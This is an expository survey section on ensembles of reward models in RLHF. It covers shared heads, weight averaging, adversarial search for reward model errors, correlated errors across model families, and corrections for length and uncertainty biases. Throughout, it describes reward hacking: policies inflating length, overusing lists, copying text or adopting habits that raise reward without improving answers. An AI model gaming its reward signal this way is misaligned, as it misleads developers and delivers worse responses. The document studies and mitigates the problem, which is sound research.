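The reward models in an ensemble can share every layer except the last, so that each is a separate head on the same network. The version that uses the least compute freezes the shared network and trains only the heads, as in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) finetunes the network along with three heads and uses the lowest of the three scores as the reward.

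Their experiment used 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models for the policy and the reward models, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. They flipped a quarter of the comparison labels. They ran PPO for 15 epochs with three kinds of reward and averaged the results over three seeds. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads avoided much of this decline and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models.

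The heads took roughly a ninth as much training as the separate models, because they needed one network trained for one pass through the data instead of three networks trained for three passes each. During PPO, the reward model takes up 1.3 billion parameters of memory instead of 3.9 billion, and scoring a response takes one forward pass instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues describe the savings as tremendous but report no measurements of memory or time.

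The heads did surprisingly well, given how little they can differ. The shorter training doesn't seem to explain this, because the separate models failed to prevent overoptimization when they were also trained for only one pass. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that several heads make better use of features that the data leave underspecified, but they don't test this. They also don't report the variance across the heads, which would show whether the heads disagreed enough for taking the minimum to make a difference.

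Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three heads because they read earlier work as showing no gain from a fourth or fifth ensemble member. However, Coste and colleagues did see a noticeable gain from the fourth. Extra heads need almost no additional compute, so testing more would be easy, though Ahmed and colleagues warn that too many might add more noise than useful diversity.

*UMM-RM* (2025) cites other evidence that heads are the weaker choice, an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. According to *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), a multi-head method called BRME adds a second training phase meant to make the variance across heads reflect confidence, then includes the lowest head's score in the reward during PPO.

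### Averaging the weights

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, takes several finetuned reward models and averages their weights, number by number, into a single model:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of two neural networks would normally ruin the result, because their hidden units can be in different orders and the average would blend units with unrelated functions. But models finetuned from the same pretrained model mostly keep their units in the same roles. Ramé and colleagues checked that averaging the weights of two such reward models gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average, a property called linear mode connectivity. To help preserve this property, they first train the new output layer by itself, so that every member starts finetuning with the same trained output layer.

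The reward models have to be similar enough to average but different enough for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues vary the order of the training data, the learning rate and the dropout rate. They also start the reward models from different checkpoints of the supervised finetuning that comes before reward training, a method they call Baklava. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward training run worked less well, because early checkpoints were inaccurate and late ones were too similar.

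For linear heads on a frozen network, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score. For whole networks, it gives nearly the mean score if the weights are close together, but the difference can be useful. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose each run learns a certain feature with probability p. Averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the weights gives it p², because the averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight either way, but one that only a fifth of runs learn gets 0.2 from score averaging and 0.04 from weight averaging.

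Rare features include the incidental details that a model uses to memorize wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, a model made by averaging two models' weights fitted fewer of the wrong labels than the average of the two models' scores did. The weight-averaged model was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs but more accurate on summaries from other policies.

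They then trained summarization policies with reinforcement learning. A policy trained on the weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, so it would rate a policy higher for reproducing its labelling errors. With two members, weight averaging also beat score averaging. They tested score averaging with no more than two members because of the compute it required, so the experiments don't show how it would have done with six. Going from six to ten members delayed the policy's collapse but didn't raise its peak performance, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

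Averaging the members' weights produces one model with one score, so there is no variance to penalize and no minimum to take. A developer who keeps the separate models to measure their disagreement has to run all of them, which averaging was meant to avoid. The method also can't combine models from different families, because their weights don't correspond. A compromise would be to average models within each family and use the averaged models as ensemble members, though Ramé and colleagues did not try this.

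The p² argument also applies when the shared feature is a bad one. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), weight averaging failed to remove a bias that the reward models shared.

### Using disagreement to find training examples

A developer can use disagreement to fix the reward models instead of penalizing it. In active learning, raters label existing responses that the ensemble members disagree on, which has had mixed results, as described earlier. Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, trains a language model to write new responses that the members disagree on, and it needs no extra labels.

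It uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second opinion R₂. The attacking model gets the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as long as R₁ scores its response above the average response from the starting policy. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. The multiplier λ is usually greater than 1, so that the attacker looks for bad responses and not just disputed ones. Suppose one response scores 3 under R₁ and 1 under R₂, while another scores 1 and −1. The gap is 2 points in both cases, but the first may simply be an excellent response that R₂ likes a little less. With λ = 2, the rewards are 1 and 3, and the attacker prefers the second.

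Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's mean. They pair each one with an above-average response from that policy and label the attacker's response as worse. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch on all of it. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

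In a test with a gold reward model, R₁ and R₂ were both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and differed only in the order of their training data. For each of 128 new prompts, the attack found a response that R₁ scored above average but the gold model scored near the bottom of the starting policy's range. A policy that had overoptimized R₁ produced such a response 1.3% of the time, and two standard attacks on text classifiers never did. Changing only the data order was therefore enough for the attack to expose serious errors.

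For three leading public reward models, with up to 340 billion parameters, R₂ came from another model. A Llama-based reward model served as R₂ for one built on Gemma and for one built on Nvidia's Nemotron-4. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against all three. For instance, the models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

Policies could train against the repaired reward models for about three times as many steps as against ordinary ones before reward hacking set in.

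Bukharin and colleagues also conclude from these experiments that a conservative objective's penalty on disagreement mostly adds noise while the policy stays near familiar text, and that disagreement becomes informative when it is large. Disagreement between two seeds correlated at only −0.05 with the gold score on ordinary responses from the starting policy, but at −0.70 on the attacker's responses. The stronger correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the attacker looks for responses that R₂ scores badly, and R₂'s scores are a reasonable measure of quality.

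R₂ also in effect supplies the labels, since nobody checks that the attacker's responses are bad before they enter the training data. If R₂ underrates a good but unusual style, the new reward model will learn to underrate it too. And an attacker rewarded for disagreement isn't trained to find responses that both models overrate.

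## Errors that diverse ensembles still share

Adv-RM rewards its attacker for finding responses on which two reward models disagree. In ordinary policy training against an ensemble, though, the policy gains most from responses that all the members overrate. Separately pretrained members can still overrate the same responses. Those in Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data.

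### Three causes

Biased labels are the simplest cause. Raters' preference for dead links, for example, misleads every member, whatever its seed or base model.

Members can also share an error when every label is correct. If better summaries tend to be longer because they cover more of the original post, the members can all learn to reward length. Their scores become inaccurate only when the policy makes its summaries longer without covering more.

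The last cause is similar extrapolation. The training data provide little information about responses far outside their range, and similar networks may extend learned patterns in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two options are almost equally likely, but underestimate it far from the training data.

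Conservative objectives can fail here even if disagreement does grow with distance. Suppose five members add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each unit of extra length, where a unit is one standard deviation of length in the training data. For a response d units longer than average, the length contributes:

| Rule | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | d |
| Minimum | 0.8d |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86d |
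| UWO, λ = 0.5 | d − 0.01d² |

The first three rules reward extra length without limit, and UWO rewards it up to d = 50. If longer responses stop being better at d = 2, none of the rules will stop the policy near that point.

### Five reward hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for reward hacks, meaning changes that raise the reward without making the responses better. They trained policies on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of T5-large models, and on each member alone, then compared the outputs with the training data. They identified five changes by hand:

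| Task | Change during training | In the preference data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Lists in about 50% of answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | Extrapolation (inferred) |
| TL;DR | Summaries twice as long | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Correlated feature (supported), then extrapolation (inferred) |
| TL;DR | Twice as much text in common with the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | Correlated feature (supported), then extrapolation (inferred) |
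| XSum/NLI | Shorter summaries | No preference data | Incomplete labels (inferred) |
| XSum/NLI | Fewer numbers | No preference data | Incomplete labels (inferred) |

The evidence is clearest for TL;DR. The summaries raters preferred were a little longer and copied a little more from the post than the ones they rejected, and training exaggerated both tendencies far beyond what was typical of the data. The data don't show whether raters liked length itself or something that came with it, so the labels may be biased. The two hacks may also overlap, because Eisenstein and colleagues measured copying in characters, and a summary that is twice as long will tend to share more characters with the post.

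Lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so no overall correlation could have taught the reward models to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues' general explanation is extrapolation, but lists made up 8% of the training data, so they were not unusual answers. Raters might have preferred lists for some kinds of question and disliked them for others, leaving the totals equal. Only three of the five policies trained on single ensemble members reached roughly 50% lists, so the other two members may have rewarded lists less. The comparison used the mean of the members' rewards, and a conservative rule might have produced fewer lists.

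In XSum/NLI, the reward models were trained on labels for whether one text follows from another. A summary that omits a defendant's age can't get the age wrong, so the reward models may have scored factual consistency correctly. But the labels don't measure how informative a summary is, and every ensemble member trained on them will share that flaw.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

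Most studies that test whether mixing model families removes shared errors use general language models that answer questions or act as judges, not reward models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if the wrong answers were random. Some of this agreement may come from questions that have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

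Having the same developer mattered less than accuracy, adding about 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models on the first leaderboard. The regression predicts that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to 74% of the questions they both miss, up from 60% for an average pair. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the judge also accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A reward model may likewise overlook the mistakes its policy is most likely to make.

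Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, which makes stray labelling errors unlikely. On 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge.

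Many of these items are ones that people disagree about, and hard items can make independent judges fail together. Kohli simulated independent judges that matched the real judges' error rates at each level of difficulty, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer division into levels. A test on comparing pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to what reward models do, gave 2.0 effective judges.

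Newer and more accurate models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
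| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different developers had more strongly correlated errors than the three Gemini models. Any two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error rate was about 8%, so when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

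Wrong benchmark labels could account for much of this correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' own mistakes were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and found almost no change, but their judges were much weaker, so wrong labels made up a smaller share of the apparent errors. The correlation among the strongest models stayed the same after an adjustment for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight models, which is somewhat better evidence against this explanation.

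The errors of the strongest models and the open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Mixing the two groups therefore gave the most independent information, but on these pairs the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong models from different developers. On 300 safety pairs, where those three averaged only 71% accuracy individually, the mixed panel did best, with a majority accuracy of 71.3% against their 68.0%. Adding weaker models thus helped only where the strong models were not much more accurate.

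The causes of these correlations are unclear. When Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight models as judges, the correlation among the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so such training alone probably isn't responsible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same errors in two different kinds of judge and suggests five possible causes, which its data can't separate: overly literal reading, conventions that the instructions leave out, similar training, reluctance to give top grades, and disagreement among the human raters.

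Whether different reward models share an error depends on the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding such a phrase to the correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these models would therefore still penalize honest expressions of uncertainty.

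The five reward models' length biases, by contrast, differed in direction. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from about 170 words to about 480. The DeBERTa model favoured the long versions, while several newer models penalized them and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. In a mixed ensemble, these biases would partly cancel, and the models would disagree about the long solutions. However, three of the five models came from one developer's training pipeline, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

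### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Some methods estimate uncertainty from how far a response lies from the training data, so they can give a warning even when every member would agree. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* is an example. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps H invertible. Uncertainty is much lower in directions where the paired responses often differed, because those directions add a lot to H, than in directions where they rarely differed. Moving twice as far in any direction doubles u.

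This method works for responses with unfamiliar features, but not for a misleading feature that varied a lot in training. Suppose length is one of the numbers in z and the two responses differ by one unit of length in each of 60,000 comparisons. For a response ten units long, the uncertainty from its length is only 10/√60,000, or 0.04. If just ten comparisons had differed in length, it would be about 3.2. The low uncertainty is justified for the data, where length does predict preference, but the method can't detect that this relationship will break down.

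The head's good results in *RewardUQ* came from tests on fixed responses rather than from policy training. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data. They warn that some other alternatives to ensembles, including random dropout, may have the same weakness because they also ignore this distance.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty restrains the policy whether or not the reward models agree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' TL;DR experiments with pretrain ensembles of base reward models, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.03 improved the policy's score from −0.82 to −0.34, as judged by T5-XXL. Raising it to 0.5 lowered the score to −0.96. With XL reward models, even the increase to 0.03 lowered the score, from 2.37 to 2.00. The right penalty therefore depends on how wrong the shared scores are, which can't be determined from the ensemble.

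All five reward hacks occurred despite a KL penalty, and a rough calculation shows why the penalty didn't prevent the lists. Suppose the starting policy writes lists in 8% of its answers, as in the preference data. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(δ/β), where δ is the extra reward for a list and β is the penalty coefficient. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, which takes an extra reward of only 0.12 points at the β of 0.05 used in that experiment. A penalty large enough to stop such a small error from spreading would also block many real improvements.

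### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

New labels on the current policy's outputs can correct an error that all the ensemble members share, provided the raters don't share it too. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiments, training one small reward model on comparisons from every round worked better than averaging the reward models from different rounds, although some overoptimization remained.

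A more recent experiment shows how quickly a policy can find new errors in its reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, while the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health conversations, rose and then fell. They then added about 15,000 pairs drawn from the policy's own outputs to the original 30,000 or so comparisons. In each new pair, one reply showed a known bad habit and the other didn't.

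The retrained reward model's test accuracy barely changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). When a policy was trained against it, the policy's MindEval score rose and then fell as before, and its undesirable behaviors were mostly new. This is weak evidence about the effect of fresh human labels, because no psychologist judged the added pairs. The preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so that model's remaining errors could have carried over into the new data.

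Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training instead. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies and may add one recurring flaw to a list. A second model checks every reply against the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each match. Late in training, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 with this method and 3.39 without it. On a creative writing benchmark, the scores were 60.8 with it and 56.0 without it.

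The method can also catch habits that show only across many replies, which ensembles of ordinary reward models can't. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so there is no reason for a reward model that scores replies separately to penalize it, and adding more such models doesn't help. The same may be true of replies that use lists. However, the method can react only after a habit has appeared, and it misses any habit that the reviewing models don't flag as bad.

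### Correcting known biases

Developers can remove some shared biases directly once they know about them. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing the activations' component along that direction before the final layer narrowed the gap between long and short answers without hurting accuracy on the short ones. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, but it didn't work well for flattery or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, neither of which seems to correspond to a single direction.

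Removing one bias can push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with no length penalty and with two strengths of penalty, using four seeds for each. Without a penalty, the policy's confidence and accuracy stayed at their initial levels. With the stronger one:

| | No penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
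| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that penalizing length discourages expressions of doubt, which reward models already score lower. The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, so the penalty may also have done some damage because it was too strong.

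Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring shorter responses. Three of the four had a stronger length bias than before. Testing a correction on a fixed dataset can therefore miss its effect on the responses that optimization selects. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough to show that the correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

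### Are ensembles still worth their cost?

Ensembles can still improve on a single reward model when their members share an error. In the Helpfulness experiment where lists came to dominate the outputs, the policy trained on the pretrain ensemble's mean scored 2.10 when evaluated by T5-XXL, compared with 1.83 for a single reward model. With a KL penalty half as strong, the single model's policy fell to 1.51, while the finetune ensemble's reached 2.20 and the pretrain ensemble's 2.29. T5-XXL may also give lists higher scores, but PaLM 2 rated the ensembles' policies higher too in the tests with XL models.

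The case for an ensemble is strongest when its members are about equally good and nobody knows which is best. Otherwise, a majority vote can do worse than the best member, as Kohli's panels show. A developer with enough trusted labels to identify that member may get better results by using it alone.

Adding members also soon stops helping much when errors are correlated. Five of Kohli's judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, and all nine were equivalent to only 2.18. After the first few reward models, a developer will probably learn more by paying people to label the policy's outputs than by adding another model.
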